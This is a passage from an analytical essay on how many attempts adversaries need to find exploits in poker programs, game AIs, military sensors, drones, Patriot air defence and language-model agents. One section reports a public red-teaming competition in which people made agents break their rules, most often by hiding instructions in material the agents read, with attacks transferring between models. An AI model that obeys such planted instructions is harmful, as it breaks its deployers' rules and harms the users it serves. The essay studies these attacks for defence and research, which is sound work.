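The source of the recordings also mattered. A million hands of the target playing against itself were useless for building a restricted Nash response, because the target never entered many of the situations that the response would lead it into. Recordings of the target playing against a probe that never folded, and called or raised at random, did work. The data-biased response could use either kind of recording, but it also did better with those from the probe.

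Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) argue in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* that an adversary who probed by playing at random for that long would almost certainly lose more than it later gained, unless it then played the same target for an extremely long time. For example, if it lost 280 millibets a hand while probing and then won 28 a hand while exploiting, it would need ten hands of exploitation to recover the loss from each hand of probing.

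### Starting with beliefs about the target

An adversary can exploit a target after far fewer hands if it already has a good idea of how targets tend to play. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all the policies the target might have. Its program draws 1,000 policies from the prior before play begins. After each hand, it gives more weight to the policies that made the target's actions likely. If someone folds and the target's cards stay hidden, it averages over all the cards the target could have held.

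The program then chooses a response to the weighted mixture of all 1,000 policies, to the most probable policy, or to one drawn at random according to the weights. Southey and colleagues tested all three methods over 200 hands of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Against targets drawn from the same prior, win rates levelled off within the first ten hands when the program responded to a single policy. When it responded to the mixture, win rates were more erratic and took longer to level off.

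Ten hands is very few, but the test was the best case for the method because the targets were drawn from the prior. The program also had only 1,000 candidates to tell apart, which in principle takes as few as ten clear yes-or-no answers. In full Texas hold'em, an expert wrote a prior that described a target with ten numbers. After 200 hands there, the program was only slightly ahead of a rival that used no prior.

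That rival, which modelled targets by counting, could wrongly conclude that the target always held a winning hand and start folding. Once it folded, it saw no more of the target's cards, so it never got the evidence that would have corrected the belief. An army that abandons a road because it overestimates the drones above it could fail to discover its error for the same reason.

Ganzfried and colleagues tested a similar method on opponents that weren't drawn from any prior. Their program played 3,000-hand matches of a three-player poker game with four cards against ten programs written by students and three that played perfectly. Players saw each other's cards only at a showdown, when at least two players stayed in to the end. The program played cautiously for 100 hands, then switched to best responses. It came first, winning 0.048 chips per hand, while the best of the perfect players won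 0.037.

Waiting for anything from 0 to 200 hands made little difference, but the prior mattered a lot. The successful version assumed that targets played roughly perfectly, with some variation. When the researchers replaced this with a prior centred on random play, the program lost 0.054 chips per hand and finished second to last of 14. So a bad starting assumption can outweigh 3,000 hands of observation, at least when the program has only a small sample of candidate policies. The researchers used ten per opponent and position, and results improved with more.

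### Why these models don't converge

*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that models built from a fixed sample of policies may never converge on the target's true policy, even after infinitely many rounds. Suppose a target plays rock 80 percent of the time, and three sampled policies play it 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. The model is a weighted average of these, so it can never put rock above 50 percent. Even if the true policy is an average of the samples, the weight usually ends up on the single sample that fits best.

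Ganzfried's method instead searches all possible policies for the most probable one, a problem that standard optimisation software can solve. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting, it played 3,000 hands against each of 100 random targets, with cards visible only at showdowns. The method overtook the sampling methods within 100 hands and ended with an average of 0.573 chips a hand, compared with 0.557 for the best sampling method and 0.576 for a true best response.

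In practice, the failure to converge reduced winnings by about 3 percent. An adversary can choose the right response even if its model is wrong. In the rock example, the adversary underestimates how often the target plays rock but still correctly plays paper. From the first hand, all the methods also outperformed the best form of cautious play, which won 0.173. That early advantage came from the prior, because the targets were again drawn from the distribution the methods assumed.

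Convergence also requires the adversary to keep collecting informative observations, and Ganzfried notes that always playing the best response to the current model doesn't guarantee this.

### Learning in advance how to adapt

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network before any match began, using as opponents strong programs, earlier versions of the network and deliberately flawed players, such as one that raises almost every time and one that folds almost every time. The network takes as input the record of all earlier hands against the current opponent, including any cards revealed, so it can adapt during a match without further training.

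In Leduc hold'em, the network won 1.10 big blinds (a standard bet) per hand against the flawed players it had trained with and 1.16 against twelve it had never met. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands from the same network, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52. About half of its winnings therefore came from what it observed during the match. Cautious play won about 0.41 against the first group and 0.53 against the second.

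Training sessions were 100 steps long, so the network learned to adapt over at most 100 hands. The result is encouraging for an adversary that can practise on many imagined targets before meeting the real one. However, the unfamiliar players were mostly variations on familiar types, and almost none of them changed how they played. The result doesn't show how the network would do against a target that tried to mislead it.

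The number of hands an adversary needs varies enormously across these studies:

| Method | Game | Hands against the target | Target's cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Nash response (Johanson and Bowling) | Texas hold'em | About 100,000 before trusting the model pays | Always visible |
| Data-biased response (Johanson and Bowling) | Texas hold'em | 100 to 1,000 for a very small gain | Always visible |
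| Switching between prepared hedges (Johanson and colleagues) | Texas hold'em | Gains within 1,000 | Not needed |
| Bayes' Bluff (Southey and colleagues) | Leduc hold'em | About 10 | Only at showdowns |
| Bayes' Bluff (Southey and colleagues) | Texas hold'em | 200, with little advantage over counting | Only at showdowns |
| Best responses from a near-perfect prior (Ganzfried and colleagues) | Three-player Kuhn poker | 0 to 200 | Only at showdowns |
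| Search over all policies (Ganzfried) | Kuhn poker | Gains from the first; best method within 100 | Only at showdowns |
| AlphaExploitem (Murgoci and colleagues) | Leduc hold'em | At most 100 in each training session | Only at showdowns |

The low figures all come from small games or from adversaries that had prepared for the kind of target they faced. Seeing the cards mattered less than either the size of the game or this preparation.

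### What people find in public matches

In January 2017, four professional poker players faced Libratus, a program for no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes the program and the 120,000-hand match, which lasted 20 days. Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Card Player reports that all four professionals lost, although an earlier version of the program had lost to a different group in 2015.

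The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* reports that the professionals, who worked together, analysed each day's hands at night but never found a strategy that won consistently. One of them, Dong Kim, told TribLive that every hole they thought they had found either wasn't real or disappeared. Sandholm told Fortune (2017) that Libratus identified the holes that were largest and that the players had exploited most often. It repaired the three most important each night, though big ones sometimes took longer.

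Luck may explain why some of the holes weren't real. The four players together played about 6,000 hands a day. Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation in limit hold'em at about 6,000 millibets a hand. With that much variation, luck would shift the average over 6,000 hands by up to about 150 millibets either way 95% of the time, while a strong player can hope to win about 50 millibets a hand. Luck probably affects results even more in no-limit games, so the professionals couldn't have confirmed a small weakness from one day's winnings. They could examine how Libratus had played, but it might have changed by the time they were sure.

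Far more people had a chance to find weaknesses in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-on-five video game Dota 2. OpenAI let the public play against it online for a few days in April 2019. By OpenAI's count, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and 29 teams won a total of 42. Thirteen of those wins therefore came from teams that had already beaten it. At the overall win rate of 0.6 percent, the 29 teams would have needed about 2,250 more games between them to win 13 more. The repeat winners had probably either found something that worked repeatedly or were much better than the average team. The totals don't show which, or how much the winners learned from each other.

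One player found a weakness much faster in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. In January 2019, DeepMind showed AlphaStar winning all ten games against two professionals. One of them, Grzegorz Komincz, had lost all five of his games but then won a live exhibition game. During that game, he repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its army back to deal with them, which gave him time to build a stronger force.

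But the version he beat was new and had to move a camera around the map as a human does, whereas the versions that won could view all the visible parts of the map at once. Komincz may have benefited from this handicap as well as from his five losses. We also can't tell from one win how often the trick would have worked.

Unlike the Go player who won with the cyclic exploit, the people in these matches had not first studied an exploit found by a computer. They still found weaknesses in some of these programs, but their success depended heavily on whether the program stayed the same.

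### From a card table to a supply road

Poker players know the rules exactly, learn the result of each hand at once and can play another within about a minute. An army usually has none of these advantages. At ten encounters a day, the rate assumed for the supply road, it would need one day to have as many encounters as there were hands in the easiest Leduc test, and 20 days to reach 200. Matching the 1,000-hand matches would take 100 days, the 100,000 hands needed for the restricted Nash response about 27 years, and the public's games against OpenAI Five about two years.

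Even these times assume that everyone on the adversary's side shares what they see and that each encounter reveals as much as a hand of poker. The fast methods also relied on a prior that fit the target. Poker researchers can construct one because they know the rules and have seen many other players, but an army facing a new drone may have little to base one on unless it has captured a related model.

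Poker may be harder in one respect, because good poker programs make small mistakes that are difficult to detect when luck affects every hand. If a drone has a flaw that lets a truck escape almost every time, a handful of encounters could reveal it once someone tries the right manoeuvre.

Libratus's opponents played about 6,000 hands between repairs. The enemy on the supply road updates its drones only every 30 days, so the drivers would have 300 encounters with them between updates.

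## What is known from systems in the field

Outside games and laboratories, a few adversaries have defeated automated systems that they couldn't copy or simulate, but they rarely counted their attempts. The table compares three such cases with a public competition against language-model agents, in which the organisers counted every attempt.

| Target | What the adversary could observe | Attempts | Time | Where the exploit came from |
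|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned detector of people, in a US test | What the detector had trained on | Eight Marines | One day | A general guess, helped by knowing the training data |
| Driverless taxis in San Francisco | Cars on public streets | No count | No figure | Probably a general guess |
| Patriot, an air-defence system with conventional software | Which missiles got through | At most 939 missiles in 345 attacks | About three years | Disputed, perhaps learned from results |
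| 22 language models acting as agents | Every reply, with a verdict on it | 1.8 million | 30 days | Partly learning, partly general tricks |

### Eight Marines and a detector

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, was developing a system to warn soldiers when people approached. A squad of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, DARPA challenged them to touch the system's robot without being detected. The system detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree as he approached.

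The Marines had no copy of the network, but they knew its training data because they had supplied it by walking for six days. This suggested that anything other than walking might fool it, a guess that required no queries. An enemy who hadn't seen the training would have less to base a guess on, which is one reason for the US military to protect its training data as well as its models' weights, as Zhang and colleagues advise.

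If the eight approaches were independent, the result would put the detection rate for such tricks below about 31 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But Marines who share a box aren't independent, and counting each pair as one approach raises the limit to 39 percent. Task & Purpose doesn't report how often the robot detected Marines who simply walked up to it that day, so the result could partly reflect a detector that often missed people even when they used no tricks. Scharre also warns that the test doesn't show what such systems could do by 2023, let alone now.

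### Traffic cones

In San Francisco in 2023, protesters found that a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless taxi made it stop and stay put until someone removed the cone. They had no more access than any pedestrian. Nobody seems to have counted how many other things they tried first, or how often the cone failed.

Driverless cars combine learned networks with rules that engineers write, and companies have good reason to include a rule that stops the car when something looks badly wrong. If such a rule stopped the taxis, the protesters exploited a safety precaution, not an error in a learned policy. A manufacturer can't simply train this weakness away, because a car that ignores strange objects is more dangerous.

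Military vehicles may share this weakness. RACER, a DARPA programme, developed software that drives off-road vehicles without detailed maps. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, the software becomes more cautious around unusual objects, such as warning cones or an awkwardly parked vehicle, and adjusts the vehicle's speed and path. An enemy could guess this before seeing the vehicle. A drone that breaks off its attack whenever it is unsure would have a similar weakness, and programming it to attack anyway would remove the weakness but make it hit the wrong target more often.

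### Russian missiles and Patriot

Ukraine uses Patriot, an American air-defence system, against Russian ballistic missiles. As far as is publicly known, Patriot's guidance is conventional automation, not a learned policy. The case is still relevant because Patriot has to predict where a missile will be, and a missile that moves unexpectedly can make the prediction wrong.

Ukraine's missile interception rate fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September, although Russia launched fewer missiles, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by The Moscow Times (2025). A Western official said the missiles had begun to behave unpredictably just before impact. Ukraine's defence attaché confirmed to Roaten that changes to the missiles' trajectories had reduced interceptions (*Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*).

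Both types of missile could already manoeuvre, but they now reportedly dive more steeply, which leaves an interceptor less time to react. According to *Iskander*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, the force a missile can turn with grows with the square of its speed, so one that arrives twice as fast can turn with four times the force. The trade-off is a shorter range.

Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* suggests how Russia might have discovered this. Russian designers may have noticed that missiles on steeper paths got through more often, then used such paths for most launches, a change that needs only new software. If so, Russia found an exploit with very little access, by comparing its own missiles' paths with the results. Ukraine's air force publishes how many missiles got through, which would have helped. But this is conjecture,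 and engineers could also have worked out the advantage of a steeper dive from physics.

There were enough launches to learn from. RUSI cites a count of 939 missiles of these two types in 345 attacks between September 2022 and late October 2025. By the formula for comparing two tactics, distinguishing an interception rate of 65 percent from one of 45 percent takes about 93 launches with each. But many of the 939 were no use for this because Ukraine has only a handful of Patriot batteries, which can't cover most places. Missiles in the same attack also tend to have the same outcome, so ten in one attack provide much less evidence than ten in separate attacks. Between June and September 2025, Ukraine intercepted none in 36 of 50 attacks, and six engagements accounted for 52 of its 67 interceptions.

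This clustering also makes it hard to know whether there was a lasting drop. RUSI's figures for 2025 are:

| Period | Missiles launched | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

October was no worse than the spring, but the summer stands out. Kyiv Dialogue, which keeps a separate monthly count, found that missile interception rates were unchanged in September, when Russia fired about 38 ballistic missiles at cities and civilian targets. At a rate of 6 percent, Ukraine would have intercepted two or three of them. One more engagement like the one in the summer, when Ukraine shot down all eight missiles, would have raised the rate to around 22 percent.

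The US Defense Intelligence Agency also blamed the missiles' new manoeuvres, but its assessment comes from USAID OIG's *Operation Atlantic Resolve* (2025), an inspector general's report on April to June. That period was before most of the summer in which Ukraine did best. The same report says that Ukraine stopped 7 of 13 missiles in one very large attack.

Several other things could have lowered the rate. Missile Matters says that Russia may have aimed more missiles at places without Patriot, and that Ukraine was short of interceptors and probably fired only one at each missile instead of two or three. If one interceptor succeeds 65 percent of the time, two independent ones succeed 88 percent of the time, so rationing alone could make a large difference. But the shortage had already begun by August, when the rate was reportedly high. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why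 Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025), the air force adds that one system can't detect missiles from every direction.

RUSI doubts that a steeper dive fully explains the drop, because Patriot's newest interceptor has hit much faster missiles in tests. It considers better decoys another plausible cause. A decoy that fools the interceptor's radar probably requires some knowledge of how that radar processes signals. A steep dive requires less knowledge, because it would trouble almost any defence.

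Whatever Russia changed may not have worked for long. By November 2025, according to Roaten, Patriot's manufacturers were working with Ukraine on a response. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation puts the interception rate for ballistic missiles at 40 percent in January 2026 and 30 percent in February. Later figures are weak evidence about guidance because a shortage of interceptors could also explain them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all 28 ballistic and hypersonic missiles in one August attack got through, days after President Zelensky had warned that Ukraine had run out of interceptors.

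### Drones that guide themselves

Drones that can operate without a radio link are a response to jamming. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) describes American work on drones that complete their missions under jamming without direct human control. Jamming such a drone may only transfer decisions from a human operator to the drone's policy.

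The established alternatives don't target the policy either. Both sides in Ukraine hang nets over supply roads and shoot drones down at close range, which works regardless of how the drone picks its target. The published accounts of the captured Russian Molniya drones describe no trick that makes them miss, though Ukraine would have good reason to keep one secret.

### A competition against text agents

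The best counts come from agents that exist only as software. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public red-teaming competition, in which participants looked for weaknesses in 22 language models by attacking them with their owners' consent. The models acted as agents, such as shopping assistants and customer support agents, in 44 simulated scenarios. Each agent had tools and a set of rules, and an attack succeeded if it made the agent break a rule.

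Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to exploit autonomous agents. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Participants saw only the agents' replies, and an automated judge quickly told them whether each attempt had worked. They succeeded in 5.7 percent of user sessions when they addressed the agent directly, and in 27.1 percent when they hid instructions in material it would read, such as a web page. Hiding instructions is closer to what an enemy could do on a battlefield, where it can usually change only what the agent encounters.

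The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single query made the models break their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, including two that hadn't been in the competition, 10 to 100 queries were enough to cause a violation in nearly every scenario.

However, 10 to 100 queries is the number needed to reuse exploits that others have already found. The 1.8 million attempts averaged about 1,860 for each combination of model and scenario. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, and one general template succeeded in 58 percent of scenarios on one model and in 33 percent on each of two models from other companies. An adversary facing a new agent can therefore start with tricks that worked on older ones. The models date from early 2025, and current ones may behave differently,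 although the organisers found only a weak relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

Text agents are much easier and cheaper to test than physical ones. A tester can start a new conversation in seconds, send the same input twice and run thousands of conversations at once. The text also reaches the agent unaltered, unlike a pattern painted on a truck. The competition's $171,800 in prize money comes to about 10 cents for each of its 1.8 million attempts, or less than $3 per success, not counting computing or the participants' time. At ten encounters a day, the rate on the supply road, that many attempts would take almost 500 years.

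A real adversary would lose more than these participants did, because a company can suspend accounts whose queries it flags, but the adversary would still not lose physical equipment such as a truck.

### RAND's doubts and DARPA's bet

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They argued that such attacks require detailed knowledge of the target and that there is often no practical way to deliver them to its sensors.

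Their experiments support the second reason better than the first. Their attack on an image classifier was only slightly weaker when they knew little about the target, and their printed patterns didn't work reliably outdoors even when they knew everything about it.

Other tests suggest that a crude general trick can work as well as a carefully computed attack. In one, adding simulated one-foot metal reflectors to vehicles in radar images lowered a recognition model's score from 57 to 32 on a 100-point scale. An adversary wouldn't need to know anything about the network to use reflectors, but retraining the model on images that included them restored its score to 56. In another test, a program identified speakers correctly 82 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70 percent under an attack computed from a speech model's weights, 56 percent with added static, and 32 percent when the recording's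 sampling rate was lowered. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the computed attack was designed to fool a program that transcribes speech, not one that identifies speakers.

Zhang and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that uses only queries. It succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when other researchers played it through the air. Zhang and colleagues say such attacks could be approaching operational relevance, though most of the tests were in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Their study did not cover decoys or adversaries who alter data inside a system's computers.

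In 2025, DARPA started Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to test such attacks. DARPA's *SABER* states that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the risks to battlefield AI systems are therefore largely unknown. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations so far have taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

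DARPA and RAND largely agree about the evidence. It makes sense to pay for tests of an attack that may not work, especially if an enemy might be the first to find out whether it does. They differ more on what an adversary could do. RAND tested printed patterns and similar tricks one at a time, while SABER will combine physical tricks with electronic warfare and cyber attacks. In Bastian's example, an attacker first jams a drone's link so that no human can correct it, then manipulates its sensor input. Attacks on a drone's sensors from outside are less open to the usual objection that an attacker who has broken into the computers has better options than misleading the AI.

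Attacking more than the model may also reveal weaknesses that a test of the model alone would miss. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian, who manages SABER, says that work on AI security has focused too much on the model. Zhang and colleagues examine an accident that supports this, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Nobody was attacking the car, but an adversary who knew about this flaw could have looked for objects that are hard to classify consistently.

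The disagreement also depends on what counts as an attack. The Marines defeated a DARPA system with a box and a tree, but they did it in a test, not a military operation, and they didn't compute anything from a model. Under a narrow definition, the test doesn't demonstrate an adversarial attack. The distinction hardly matters to an army that wants to know whether an enemy can get past its sensors.

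### What SABER will measure

SABER's plan includes two nine-month exercises with four experiments each, first against a self-driving ground vehicle and then against a drone with rotors. The attackers try to reduce the vehicle's average speed or make the drone's mission fail. Bastian scores them with

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

where $P$ is the share of its normal performance that the target keeps under attack, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. A higher $R$ means a more effective team. Suppose the weights are equal and $P$, $T$ and $C$ all start at 0.5, so that $R$ is 2. If the team halves the time it needs and changes nothing else, $R$ rises to 2.4. That is the 20 percent improvement DARPA wants by the third experiment, achieved without any additional damage to the target.

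Unlike most academic work, DARPA's SABER program will measure the effort of finding an exploit as well as the exploit's effect. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the program will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, and that the attackers' computing will count towards their score. The attackers will get some general information about each target and perhaps a surrogate to practise on. Each experiment will last at least seven days.

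Even the black-box tests will probably be easier for attackers than a war, because they can repeat experiments, learn from each one, and fail without losing anyone. They may also do well on the speed measure by using tricks that have little to do with AI. For example, a few warning cones might lower the ground vehicle's average speed if it comes from RACER. One question in the FAQ is based on the assumption that it does, and DARPA doesn't correct this in its answer.

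SABER is still in progress, and DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award to BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026, which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) values at $3.9 million. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop attacks in the physical world. The plan begins with four months of preparation. Depending on which contract marks the start of the schedule, two or three of the ground-vehicle experiments should have taken place by the end of November 2026, and the drone exercise should begin between March and June 2027.

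### Which attempts go unreported

The public cases are not a random sample of attempts. People tell the story of the Marines in the box because the trick worked and is funny, and few would have repeated it if the camera had spotted the Marines immediately.

Reports that leave out failed attempts make exploits seem easier to find than they are. Suppose 100 groups each try up to ten tactics against some target, and each tactic has a 1 percent chance of working. About ten groups succeed, after 5.4 attempts on average. If only those groups report their results, an exploit seems to take about five attempts, when the true average is 100. Research has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many published attacks but failed with others, and they suspect that some published results were cherry-picked.

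Secrecy can keep successful exploits out of the public record. An army with a working exploit has good reason to hide it, because a defender who discovered it could train against it. The defender may not notice the exploit either. If it makes a drone fly past a truck, the drone's operators see only a flight that found nothing. A defender who does notice would rarely want other enemies to know. SABER is a secret-level programme, and DARPA has to approve any publication, so results that show a serious weakness in an American system may be the least likely to appear.

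Nobody outside the armies involved can tell which effect is larger. A count of all attempts, including failures, would help most, but it is missing even in the best-documented military case. Ukraine publishes how many missiles Russia launched and how many Ukraine shot down, but not how many Ukraine tried to shoot down.
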